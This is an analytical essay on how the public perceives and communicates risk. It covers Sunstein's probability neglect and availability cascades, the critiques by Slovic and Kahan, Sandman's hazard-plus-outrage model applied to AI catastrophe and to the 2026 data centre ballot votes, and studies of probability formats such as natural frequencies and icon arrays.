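By the time the EPA announced its first figure on Alar, demand for apples had collapsed and many schools had stopped serving them. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. A United Nations panel later concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people, although some scientists continued to defend the original warning.

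Sunstein says that the EPA's cautions about the low probability had little effect on the public's demand for action. This would be good evidence of neglect if the public had believed the EPA. But the NRDC had put the risk at 1 in 4,200, and for a parent who trusted the NRDC more, buying a different fruit was an easy way to avoid a risk of that size. The scare therefore doesn't show whether people neglected probability or believed the wrong figure.

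### Anthrax letters and empty aeroplanes

Misinformation played a smaller part in the anthrax scare of October 2001. By Sunstein's early count, four people died and about a dozen others fell ill, while fear of opening the mail spread across the country. He considers the fear out of proportion but accepts that extensive precautions may have been justified, because nobody knew the probability of a major outbreak. The low death toll does not show that the danger looked small, or should have, during the attacks. Sunstein allows that people who cannot assign probabilities at all can reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

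Many Americans also avoided flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Driving is much more dangerous than flying, so switching to driving could have killed people. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) argues that airport security might cause more deaths than it prevents if the inconvenience leads people to drive. Kuran and Sunstein had earlier said the same about the measures that followed the unexplained crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996. Those measures cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Neither paper estimates the number of extra road deaths.

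A made-up example shows how such deaths could occur and why they would be hard to count. Suppose travellers switch 50 million journeys from air to road, and the chance of dying on each journey is 1 in 500,000 by car and 1 in 5,000,000 by plane.

- By car: 50,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 100 expected deaths
- By plane: 50,000,000 × 1/5,000,000 = 10 expected deaths

The switch from flying to driving would cause 90 deaths, which would be hard to detect because tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year and the total varies with the weather and the economy. To blame an increase on fear of flying, researchers would have to estimate how many people would have died without the attacks, show that the extra victims would otherwise have flown, and rule out other causes, such as people driving badly because they were shaken. Even then, some travellers might have switched to avoid queues at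 airports rather than out of fear.

Even a reliable estimate of the deaths would not show that travellers had neglected probability. In September 2001, past accident rates were a poor guide to the risk of another hijacking, and some people may have thought the risk was high. Others knew it was tiny but did not want to spend the flight terrified. Sunstein thinks that not flying can be rational for someone who cannot get rid of the fear.

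The shark scare of the same summer is a better candidate for neglect, because the odds were public. According to *Time* magazine's cover story, a shark attack was about 30 times less likely than being struck by lightning. Sunstein found 940 references to shark attacks in a news database over one month, though there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. But this count doesn't measure how frightened swimmers were.

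Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases to illustrate the theory, and they joke in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' own reliance on the availability heuristic. Scares selected because they look excessive in hindsight can show how expensive a fear becomes once it spreads, but not how often the public is wrong.

### How a fear spreads

Kuran and Sunstein explain the spread of such fears as an availability cascade. When some people express a fear, the danger comes to mind more easily for others. Those people therefore find it more plausible and repeat it, which brings it to mind more easily still. People take part both because they learn from what others seem to believe (an informational cascade) and because they want to win approval or avoid blame (a reputational cascade).

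An informational cascade can mislead people who reason well. Suppose a neighbourhood is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each resident has a private clue that points the right way two times out of three. The first two residents each report that their clue points to danger. A third resident's clue points to safety. Each report of danger doubles the odds of danger, and her own clue halves them:

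2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour of danger

She sensibly agrees with her neighbours. Everyone after her is in the same position, so 100 people may repeat a belief based on two clues. If the neighbourhood is safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two clues will both be wrong.

People who know better can then keep quiet to protect their reputations. At Love Canal, people who questioned the alarming studies risked being called accessories to a cover-up. According to Kuran and Sunstein, officials who seem to have doubted that terrorists caused the TWA crash pretended to take the theory seriously, because denying it would have looked callous. A mistaken belief can survive for years this way, since a lone doubter who speaks up becomes unpopular and changes little.

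Activists can start a cascade deliberately. Gibbs and her colleagues carried a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news, and the NRDC planned for its message to reach consumers through many media outlets at once. Kuran and Sunstein call such people availability entrepreneurs, but do not think the results are always bad. A campaign can draw attention to a serious danger people have ignored, or make it acceptable to complain about second-hand smoke. Cascades can also hide a danger. If a community treats women who report rape as liars, fewer will report it, and rape will seem rarer than it is.

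This theory explains how millions of people could come to share a false belief about how likely harm is, which is different from neglecting probability.

### Sunstein's case for shielding the law

Sunstein worries most that elected politicians will turn excessive fear into law. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), he and Zeckhauser argue that governments under public pressure neglect probability much as individuals do. Money spent on a tiny risk can't be spent on a larger one. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the United States could save another 60,000 lives a year at no extra cost by spending its safety budget differently.

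Sunstein wants specialists who are partly insulated from public alarm to review proposed rules and compare their costs and benefits. He finds some support in American courts. In a case about workplace chemicals, the Supreme Court suggested that a one in a billion chance of cancer would be too small to justify regulation, while one in a thousand might well be large enough. Another court struck down an EPA ban on asbestos products. By the agency's figures, banning asbestos shingles would have cost $23–34 million and saved an average of 0.32 lives, or $72–106 million per life.

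He does not think officials should ignore a fear just because it is unfounded. Fear is unpleasant, and it can damage the economy if people stop flying or opening their mail. He thinks governments should try information first, but if that fails and a cheap measure would reassure people, they should take it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to mounted police at night. The sound of the horses may comfort residents more than a squad car would, even if mounted police catch fewer criminals. Such measures can also backfire, because regulating something suggests it is dangerous.

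When people are too calm about a serious risk, Sunstein recommends that officials show vivid images of the worst outcome and say little about probability, as some campaigns against smoking and reckless driving do. He answers the objection that this is manipulation by arguing that it is acceptable if the danger is real and the government is democratically accountable, since voters are likely to rebel against objectionable manipulation. He is less comfortable with state lotteries, which use pictures of wealth to sell tickets that are almost certain to lose.

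Sunstein expects voters to notice when officials have frightened them too much, but this accountability is a weak safeguard, because his case for insulated experts assumes that frightened voters judge risks badly. On Noggle's view, a campaign that frightens people avoids being manipulative only if the fear is appropriate to the danger. When the campaign leaves out probability, that depends almost entirely on whether officials have chosen the right risk. Mistakes would also be hard to undo. Sunstein knows of no proven way for governments to calm a fear, and his best suggestion is to change the subject.

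### Fairness, consent and culture

Slovic rejects the assumption that the public is wrong whenever it disagrees with experts. In his view, experts mostly count deaths, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can control it and who bears it. He calls these "rival rationalities" and argues that each side should respect the other's insights. Suppose skiing and a chemical plant each kill ten people a year. The skiers chose the risk and enjoyed the sport, while the plant's neighbours may never have agreed to the risk and may get none of the profits. Someone can know both death tolls, reason correctly about probability and still want stricter rules for the plant.

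In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls Sunstein's position the "irrational weigher" theory, because it treats people as weighing costs and benefits badly. He contrasts it with a "rational weigher" theory from economics, in which people weigh them well and emotion is only a by-product. His own "cultural evaluator" theory is that people often judge what it would mean for society to accept a risk. Someone who values private enterprise may see strict controls on nuclear power as an insult to that way of life, while someone who distrusts big business may see them as affirming their own. On this account, emotion helps people recognise which position fits their values.

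In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to form perceptions of risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural worldviews. They argue that this tendency explains several things better than Sunstein's theory does, including why individuals differ about the same risk, why experts disagree with one another and why political fights over risk are so bitter. A bias that everyone shares would not easily explain why one neighbour fears a power station and another welcomes it.

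If they are right, handing decisions to experts corrects factual errors but also separates the law from the public's ideas of a good society. Kahan and colleagues concede that this separation might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, since a dry calculation of costs and benefits can keep the law out of a divisive contest between ways of life. Kahan makes the same suggestion in a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). But he and his colleagues would prefer procedures that let the public take part while keeping regulation rational and respectful of different worldviews.

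### Values or blunders

Sunstein had already accepted part of Slovic's argument. He agrees that governments should give special attention to risks that fall on poor or disadvantaged people. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that a democracy may give priority to regulating coal-fired power plants even if regulating bicycles would save more lives. But Sunstein doubts that such values explain most disagreements with experts. He thinks probability neglect is a large part of the reason people worry far more than experts about sharks or terrorism. He writes that governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders".

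Sunstein (2006) gave a similar answer to Kahan and colleagues in *Misfearing*. He argued that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, people's limited ability to gather and process information, and not an alternative to it. He attributed much of the difference between cultural groups to social influence. Two groups may fear different things because their members listen to different people, as in a local cascade, and not because their fears express deep commitments. Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural worldviews also pervade experts' judgements, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's perceptions as products of bounded rationality.

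Part of this dispute is about facts. How many children Alar would have given cancer does not depend on anyone's values, so someone who puts the risk at 1 in 4,200 when it is 1 in 250,000 is wrong, even if the belief expresses their worldview. It is also a factual question whether worldviews shape such estimates, and whether experts insulated from politics make fewer mistakes than elected politicians.

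Researchers could test the competing explanations by describing a proposed waste site and separately varying the chance that it will harm a resident and whether residents voted to accept it. They would also need to check that people believed the stated chance. If opposition fell when residents had consented, even though the danger was the same, that would support Slovic. If people believed the chance was a hundred times smaller but were just as afraid, that would support Sunstein, and the same survey could find both results.

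The results would not settle how much consent should count. One person may think an imposed death is worse than a chosen one, while another thinks the law should save as many lives as possible. They could agree on every probability and still disagree about which site is the greater risk, because they disagree about what a measure of risk should include. Cost-benefit analysis also requires that choice, since an expert who counts every death equally has decided that consent adds nothing to the harm.

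## The hazard-plus-outrage model and AI

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, defines risk to include consent, fairness and trust as well as expected deaths. Philosophers haven't settled whether consent belongs in a measure of risk, but officials facing an angry town can't wait for them to decide.

Sandman was a professor at Rutgers University when he began giving a speech called "Apathy Versus Hysteria" in 1985. By 1987 he had recast it as "Hazard Versus Outrage", and he delivered versions of it about 200 times over the next five years. He published the idea in a two-page EPA Journal article, *Risk Communication* (1987), and set it out in full in *Responding to Community Outrage* (1993), which he wrote for companies and agencies that have a small hazard and a furious public. He describes himself as a populariser of other people's research.

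### Hazard, outrage and the plus sign

Sandman uses "hazard" for what experts call risk, which is roughly expected harm. Outrage is everything else about a risk that upsets people, such as who imposed it, who profits from it and whether the company lies about it. He then redefines risk:

Risk = Hazard + Outrage

The plus sign is a simplification, because deaths and anger have no common unit. For technical readers Sandman writes R = f(H, O), meaning only that risk depends on both. His examples suggest different functions. He says that skiing is "literally not very risky", despite its many injuries, because skiers choose it and feel no outrage. That fits multiplication, since any hazard times zero is zero. But he also says that someone with a 1 in 3 chance of being shot by a sniper today would take the threat seriously however little outrage they felt, which fits addition better. In *Revisiting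 the Sandman Outrage Model*, Gruetzmacher replaces the plus sign with multiplication to suggest that the two terms strengthen each other, though this does not fit the sniper example.

Sandman starts from a correlation of about 0.2 between how many people a risk kills and how upset the public gets about it, so deaths account for only 4% of the variance in upset. He gives no source for the figure, though he cites a 1987 EPA study, *Unfinished Business*, that also found low correlations between technical risk and public concern.

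Most experts blame such figures on public ignorance. Sandman thinks people usually overestimate a hazard because they are outraged, and that explaining the numbers better will therefore do little good. He asks readers to imagine an audience that has just accepted an expert's argument that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant. He says that audience would still choose dioxin if asked which of the two the government should regulate. That is plausible, but both the audience and its answer are hypothetical.

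### The twelve components

*Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists the main sources of outrage as pairs. Several also appear in the dread factor from the hazard surveys. The examples in the last column come from Sandman's book.

| Less outrage | More outrage | Example of the "more" end |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Coerced | Someone pushes you down a mountain on skis |
| Natural | Industrial | Radon gas from factory waste instead of rock |
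| Familiar | Exotic | Riding an elephant instead of driving a car |
| Not memorable | Memorable | A chemical on apples, which recalls Snow White |
| Not dreaded | Dreaded | Cancer instead of emphysema |
| Chronic | Catastrophic | A year's smoking deaths, all in Chicago on one day |
| Knowable | Unknowable | Radiation, which nobody can see or feel |
| Individually controlled | Controlled by others | Holding the meat while someone else carves |
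| Fair | Unfair | Living beside a plant whose benefits go elsewhere |
| Morally irrelevant | Morally relevant | A police chief announces the "optimal" number of molested children |
| Trustworthy sources | Untrustworthy sources | A company corrects only the errors that made its plant look dangerous |
| Responsive process | Unresponsive process | A developer keeps its plans secret and ignores phone calls |

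The source of a risk can greatly change how people react to it, as happened with radon in New Jersey. State officials estimated that natural radon gave people in 30% of homes in the north of the state a 1 to 3 in 100 lifetime risk of lung cancer, but few residents would spend $20 on a test. Yet when the state tried to move soil contaminated by an old paint factory to a quarry in Vernon, hundreds of residents pledged to lie down in front of the trucks, even though the soil would have given off about as much radiation as the average Vernon basement.

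Sandman's account of catastrophe resembles probability neglect. He thinks people attend mostly to probability when they choose a risk, which is why a likely speeding ticket deters drivers more than an unlikely crash. When someone else imposes the risk, people attend mostly to how bad it could be. He writes that they are not reassured to hear that a company might destroy half the continent but that the chances are really low.

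### When to raise outrage and when to lower it

Kendall (2003), in *Risky Business*, a magazine interview, drew from Sandman a description of four kinds of communication:

- **High hazard, low outrage:** public education, which tries to alarm people who are too calm, for example about hepatitis B vaccination.
- **Moderate hazard, moderate outrage:** stakeholder relations, a conversation with people who are concerned but still willing to listen.
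- **Low or moderate hazard, high outrage:** outrage management, which means listening, apologising and sharing control.
- **High hazard, high outrage:** crisis communication, which helps people bear a justified fear and gives them something to do.

In this model, an organisation lowers outrage by changing how it behaves. After a dispute in Japan about whether an incinerator was burning hot enough to be safe, its operators put a seven-foot neon sign on the roof showing the temperature. When medical waste washed up on American beaches in the late 1980s, New Jersey officials insisted that it was not hazardous, and the public stayed upset. After Rhode Island's health commissioner called it disgusting, promised to stop it and then said the danger to health was essentially zero, people there began asking how much the clean-up would cost.

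For serious hazards, the job is to "increase the outrage to match". Sandman praises Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the campaign against second-hand smoke for doing this. He estimates that second-hand smoke causes less than 10% of the harm from smoking but around 90% of the outrage, and that the campaign saved tens of thousands of lives, at least 90% of them smokers'.

If those figures are right, the campaign succeeded because people were disproportionately upset about the smaller part of the danger. That may have been excellent public health, but it did not make anyone's fear fit the danger. Natural radon raises a related problem because it has no owner who lied or refused to listen. A campaigner who wanted people to be outraged about it would have to find a culprit or invent one. Under Noggle's account of manipulation, a frightening radon leaflet would be acceptable if the fear fit the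 danger, but inventing a culprit would not be.

### Evidence from consulting and from measurement

Most of the evidence for this advice is Sandman's consulting experience. Nearly all the clients in his book are anonymous, so readers cannot check what happened to them or count the times the same advice failed. He admits that a company can do everything right by his standards and still end up in serious trouble.

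Sandman cites a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people read one of two invented news stories about power lines. In one, every expert rated the danger at about 7 out of 10. In the other, half said 7 and half said 3. The second story frightened readers more, although its average rating was only 5. Sandman suggests that disagreement makes people doubt that the experts know what they are doing and think the true figure "might be 14".

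Lachlan and Spence (2010), in *Communicating Risks*, examined whether researchers can measure hazard and outrage as Sandman describes them. The data from their first laboratory study fitted the model, and in the second they succeeded in manipulating hazard and outrage. They then used the measures in a field study. Perceptions of risk also differed by sex and race. The measures are useful because nobody could test the advice without them, but showing that outrage can be measured does not show that an apology or a neon sign makes people judge a hazard more accurately.

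Gruetzmacher, an industrial hygienist, later sorted the twelve components into biases, values and trust. He considers biases the easiest to address and trust the hardest to build, but he bases this on professional experience and reports no new data.

The surveys of 30 hazards fit the model less well, since they gave little support to the idea that unfamiliar or poorly understood hazards seem riskier. A defender could reply that respondents were rating the risk of dying and had set their outrage aside. But if outrage makes people overestimate hazards, as Sandman claims, it should have affected those ratings.

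### Whose quiet, and whose estimate of the hazard

Burton (1999) objects in *Advice on Making Nice* that the method helps polluters divide their critics. Sandman charged between $650 and $1,200 an hour, and his clients included Exxon, Union Carbide and Shell. When Shell wanted to extract gas from the Peruvian rainforest, it drew on his approach and invited about 90 groups to workshops. According to Burton, the agenda covered how the project should proceed but not whether it should. Some groups took part and others refused, which a critic of Shell called a classic case of divide and rule.

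Sandman told Kendall that he would work for a company that had killed people, but only if it was prepared to say so once the danger was over. He tells clients with a serious hazard to fix it, because an apology will not save anyone's life. Kendall asked whether calming people might take away the pressure to fix things. Sandman conceded that this was a danger in the short term, but appealed to a "law of conservation of outrage", by which people who calm down about one problem turn their energy to another, perhaps a bigger one.

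His own examples count against this law. He recalls that students in the 1970s fought for seats on university committees, won them and then rarely turned up. The advisory panels that chemical companies set up for their neighbours have trouble keeping up attendance. He also describes apathy about risk as humanity's natural state. If so, many of the people a company has calmed down will stop taking part.

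A more basic difficulty is that the advice requires someone to know the hazard first. A consultant who underestimates it will calm people who ought to be worried. Sandman says he is not an expert in risk assessment. He reads the client's documents and material from activists and government agencies, and about once a year he phones an outside expert. He assumes experts are right about hazard more often than not, but acknowledges that most were slow to recognise the dangers of radiation and the pesticide DDT. Burton thinks Sandman tends to take clients at their word, and quotes a writer who accused him of repeating Shell's version of its conduct in Nigeria.

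Outrage may also be right even when the hazard is tiny. Sandman agrees with this objection, and it is the most attractive part of his position. If a factory's emissions are harmless but its managers lied about them, he thinks the neighbours' anger is entirely justified and the managers should apologise and change. But the word "outrage" covers both the neighbours' anger at the lie, which fits what the managers did, and their fear of the emissions, which does not fit the danger. A good apology could address the anger, and accurate measurements could address the fear if the neighbours believed them.

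### Two AI risks on the same list

*Public perception of AI is a signal but are we paying attention*, an article for communication professionals, applies Sandman's formula to AI. It describes a video in which Hank Green lists his fears about AI and Cal Newport, a computer scientist, compares each one with what he thinks is likely. The article treats the gap between Green's fears and Newport's expectations as something risk communication research predicts. This uses Newport's opinion to measure the hazard, although other computer scientists would give very different estimates. A handbook chapter, *Communicating and Perceiving Risks of Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Technology*, assesses how useful various models of risk communication could be for research on AI.

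"AI" covers risks so different that a single outrage score for it would mean little. The table below compares a catastrophic loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system that is causing mass deaths, with a data centre at the edge of a town. The entries are judgements based on Sandman's descriptions, not survey results.

| Component | Catastrophic loss of control | Local data centre |
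|---|---|---|
| Voluntary? | No. People can avoid chatbots but not the catastrophe | No, unless residents get a say |
| Natural? | No | No |
| Familiar? | Chatbots are, the catastrophe is not | Partly. It looks like a warehouse |
| Memorable? | Yes, through films, but with no real case to recall | Yes, once bills rise or building starts |
| Dreaded? | Yes, for those who can picture it | Mildly, more if people fear for their water |
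| Catastrophic? | Yes, in the extreme | No. The harms are gradual |
| Knowable? | Hardly. Experts disagree | Largely. Meters can record power, water and noise |
| Who controls it? | A few companies and governments | The company, utility and local officials |
| Fair? | Everyone bears the risk, and developers profit most | Costs fall locally, and many benefits go elsewhere |
| Morally relevant? | Yes. Some people gamble with others' lives | Yes, where it pollutes or takes public money |
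| Trustworthy sources? | Doubtful. Developers judge their own products | Doubtful if the company negotiated in secret |
| Responsive process? | Ordinary people have few places to object | Better. There are hearings and sometimes a vote |

Loss of control is more outrageous than the data centre on catastrophe, dread, knowability and responsiveness, and the data centre is clearly worse only on memorability. Going by the list, campaigners should find it easier to rouse people against loss of control. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the opposite has happened. They write that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. The reasons they suggest include that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They recommend talking about concrete harms.

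Sandman can explain this with two of the eight components he mentions more briefly. Outrage is stronger when neighbours can act together and when they can eliminate a risk completely. A town can hold a meeting about a data centre and stop it, but it cannot do much about a laboratory in another state. The explanation is sensible, but it shows how flexible the model is. Sandman counts at least 35 components in the research literature, and when he wrote the book nobody had worked out how much weight each deserved, so someone can use them to account for almost any level of outrage after the fact.

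### The votes of November 2026

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction in some way, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against the data centres in 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

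The grievances about data centres in news reports match several of the twelve components. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility costs and pollution, and adds that Black environmental organisers had been fighting on these issues for years. In Texas, where the projected cost of a sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching $3.3 billion, the complaint was also about fairness. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, as saying that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres.

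None of these grievances is about AI escaping human control, so the votes are weak evidence of how much Americans fear that. They also don't show that people are less outraged by loss of control than by data centres, because no town voted on loss of control. The reasons also come from reporters and organisers, and voters might have had others.

Higher bills and dirtier air are real harms, and people can vote against them calmly, so it would be a mistake to treat the results as an outburst of outrage over a small hazard. Sandman describes a similar case in which an electric utility complained that residents near a proposed power plant "perceived" its risks to them as greater than its benefits. He found that the risks were modest but the benefits to the neighbourhood were even smaller, so the residents were right. He told the company that it could offer them a better deal, force the plant on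 them or do without it.

He would probably advise data centre companies to promise each town a veto and then negotiate. In his experience, communities that can refuse a project ask for less than those that feel powerless. The claim would be fairly easy to test by comparing towns that had a guaranteed veto before a company arrived with similar towns that did not. The November votes cannot test it because those towns had the chance to refuse, and it is unknown how their residents would have felt without it.

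### When experts dispute the hazard

Engineers can measure much of what worries residents about a data centre, so a communicator has some basis for deciding whether a town is too anxious or too relaxed. Communicators have no such basis for judging people's fear of a catastrophic loss of control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one expert puts the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people this century at 1 in 10, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000,000.

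- First expert: 1/10 × 8 billion = 800 million expected deaths
- Second expert: 1/10,000,000 × 8 billion = 800 expected deaths, or 8 a year

Under Sandman's advice, a communicator who trusts the first expert should raise outrage as far as possible, and one who trusts the second should try to calm people down. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 1 in 20, or 400 million expected deaths. This amounts to siding with the first expert, since the average would hardly change if the second expert's figure were a thousand times lower.

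Sandman's method for handling disputes between experts suits smaller disagreements. He imagines a company that puts the risk from its emissions at 1 in 100 million, while the EPA says 1 in 10 million and an environmental group says 1 in a million. He advises the company to announce the whole range, so that a dispute it would lose becomes ordinary uncertainty. This works because even the highest figure is small, so the company can keep treating its problem as one of outrage. A range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 would honestly describe the two experts' views on AI, but people could not tell from it whether to be frightened.

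His remarks on global warming, made when he considered its future effects highly uncertain, are more helpful. He thought the useful questions were how much more people would know in a few years, how much would be lost by waiting if the problem proved serious, and how much would be lost by acting early if it did not. He later told Kendall that the case for acting against an unlikely disaster rests on precaution, and that advocates weaken it by insisting the disaster is certain. Someone could take this approach to AI without deciding which experts are right. But it is advice about what to do and how confident to sound, and it leaves open how much outrage would match the hazard.

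Extinction also blurs the line between hazard and outrage. Sandman counts deaths as hazard but lists effects on future generations as a source of outrage. This distinction matters little for a data centre. But for someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is that nobody would live afterwards, the hazard would leave out much of the harm. A communicator who matched outrage to hazard would then aim for too little outrage.

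Sandman observes that people who cannot judge a hazard for themselves go by whether they trust the person describing it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* shows how readily this can happen with AI. Its writers doubt a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yet they say they are qualified to assess only the claims in a chapter on alarmism, which argues that people have often ignored catastrophic risks. Going by trust makes sense when a single company with a long record of lying says its factory is safe. It helps much less when honest and knowledgeable people disagree. If the power line study is a guide, hearing them disagree may frighten the public more than hearing them all agree that the danger is serious.

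## Trials of numbers, frequencies and icon arrays

Sandman doubted that explaining a risk better would calm an outraged public. Medical researchers have a more immediate reason to explain risks better, because patients have to weigh side effects and test results. In a typical experiment, everyone receives the same probability, but some people see it as a percentage and others as a count or a picture. The researchers then measure how well people understand the number, how large it seems or, less often, how much it worries them.

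Fear fits a danger only if worry rises and falls with the danger's probability. A format can make that probability easier to understand without making worry follow it.

### Numeracy and feeling

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Researchers usually measure it with a short test, which might ask how many even numbers to expect in 1,000 rolls of a die, or whether 1 in 100 is a larger risk than 1 in 1,000. Some questionnaires instead ask people to rate their own skill with numbers. According to *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, a practical understanding of probability and statistics is one of the strongest general predictors of good decisions.

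In *Numeracy and decision making*, Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) reported four studies in which framing had less effect on highly numerate people, who were more likely to see that a 90% chance of survival is the same as a 10% chance of death. But highly numerate people also tended to draw stronger or more precise feelings from numbers and from comparisons between them. Feelings unrelated to the numbers had more influence on less numerate people. General intelligence did not explain these differences.

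If numbers themselves arouse feelings in numerate people, their worry might follow probability more closely than other people's. But Peters and colleagues noted that responding to numbers in this way can also lead to worse decisions. For example, people found the gamble described earlier more attractive with a 5-cent loss added, although the loss lowers its expected value from $1.75 to $1.71. In studies that included accountants and actuaries, Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2019, *The loss-bet paradox*) found that highly numerate people were more likely than others to rate the worse bet as the better one, presumably because they are quicker to compare the $9 prize with the 5 cents. Similarly, a numerate reader might feel alarmed to learn that a risk has doubled, even if it has only gone from one in a million to two in a million.

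### Natural frequencies and test results

Counting people instead of quoting percentages can make some calculations much easier. Suppose 2% of the people who attend a screening clinic have a certain disease. The test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm to 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive may think they have a 90% chance of being ill. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a much lower figure:

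(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 = 15.5%

The answer is easier to find by imagining 1,000 people at the clinic:

- 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive
- 980 do not have it, and 98 of them test positive
- 116 people test positive in total, and 18 of those 116, or 15.5%, are ill

Counts like these, which all come from one group of people, are natural frequencies. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* compared them with a method that multiplies the odds of illness before the test by a likelihood ratio. In this example, odds of 20 to 980 multiplied by a ratio of 9 become 180 to 980. Among 329 medical and psychology students, 36.2% found the right answer with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds, though the advantage was not apparent among the psychology students alone.

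A patient who believes the figure is 90% will probably be more frightened than one who knows it is 15.5%, so natural frequencies could make some fears more fitting by correcting a mistaken probability, though not by reducing probability neglect.

The term also causes confusion. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining the risk of broken bones, applies it to any statement of the form "X out of 100 people like you". Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reserve it for sets of counts like those in the screening example, because they think the looser use has made the evidence look contradictory. Sets of counts help people solve screening problems by simplifying the calculation. Reading a single figure such as "20 in 100" requires no calculation, so that benefit is no reason to prefer it to "20%".

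### When a count is more frightening than a percentage

A risk can also seem more alarming when it is stated as a count rather than a percentage. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether a mental patient would commit an act of violence after leaving hospital, given another expert's estimate of the risk. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

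Follow-up studies suggested that the two formats led to different judgments because a percentage brought to mind one person who would probably not hurt anyone, while a count produced images such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". The clinicians' expertise did not protect them from this effect. The result does not show which group was right, because the decision to keep a patient in hospital also depends on how bad the violence would be and how much the patient's freedom matters.

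Slovic and colleagues link the finding to denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the number of cases and overlook the total they come from. In an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, people could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

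Patients and the public do not seem to react to a count of this kind as the clinicians did. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on health risks published up to 2020. They found strong evidence that "10%" and "10 in 100" seem equally likely to people. None of the main experiments behind this finding measured worry, so people might still find the count more upsetting. The evidence on the effect of changing the denominator was inconsistent. In one experiment, pictures with more people in them increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

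Changing the numbers used to express the same risk has a clearer effect. People tend to think a risk of "1 in 10" is larger than "10 in 100", and it tends to worry them more. Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings that showed this effect and 6 that did not. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* describes an experiment on heart disease in which the "1 in" format increased people's perceived risk, their worry and their intention to live more healthily. This could be a problem for very small risks, which communicators often express as one in some large number.

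### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of symbols in which the coloured ones show how many people are affected. For a risk of 4 in 100, it might contain 4 red figures and 96 white ones, so readers see the people who are unharmed as well as those who are harmed.

Summaries of the research usually recommend icon arrays. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* notes that they often help people recall and understand risks better than text alone, perhaps especially people with low numeracy. In one clinical study, however, patients who saw an icon array were worse at recalling the exact figures shortly afterwards, but no worse at grasping the general point. *Beyond Fracture Probability* says the gain in understanding is substantial and lasting, even for people with very low numeracy.

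In the first part of their review, Ancker and colleagues examined 218 findings on how well people identified, remembered, compared or calculated with single probabilities. They rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient, largely because the experiments were too different to combine, which also makes it hard to say how much a typical reader gains. Their firmer conclusions were fairly narrow. For instance, people remembered a risk better when the icons were human figures instead of blocks, and calculated better from a bar chart with number labels than from either the chart or the numbers alone.

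Icon arrays can falsely reassure some people. In the focus groups in *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention*, only half the members of the public realised that an array of red and green faces showed they were at increased risk of heart disease. The others were confused or thought they were safe.

The second part of the review by Ancker and colleagues covers how likely a risk seems and how people feel about it. The table shows some of the comparisons.

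| Change in format | How likely the harm seems | Worry or concern |
|---|---|---|
| "10%" becomes "10 in 100" | No change | No data |
| "10 in 100" becomes "1 in 10" | Rises | Rises |
| "4 in 100" becomes 4 red and 96 white icons | Falls | Unclear |
| "4 in 100" becomes 4 red icons alone | Rises | No change |
| 4 red and 96 white icons appear beside "4 in 100" | No change | No change |
| Stories of people who suffered harm appear beside a number | Rises | No data |

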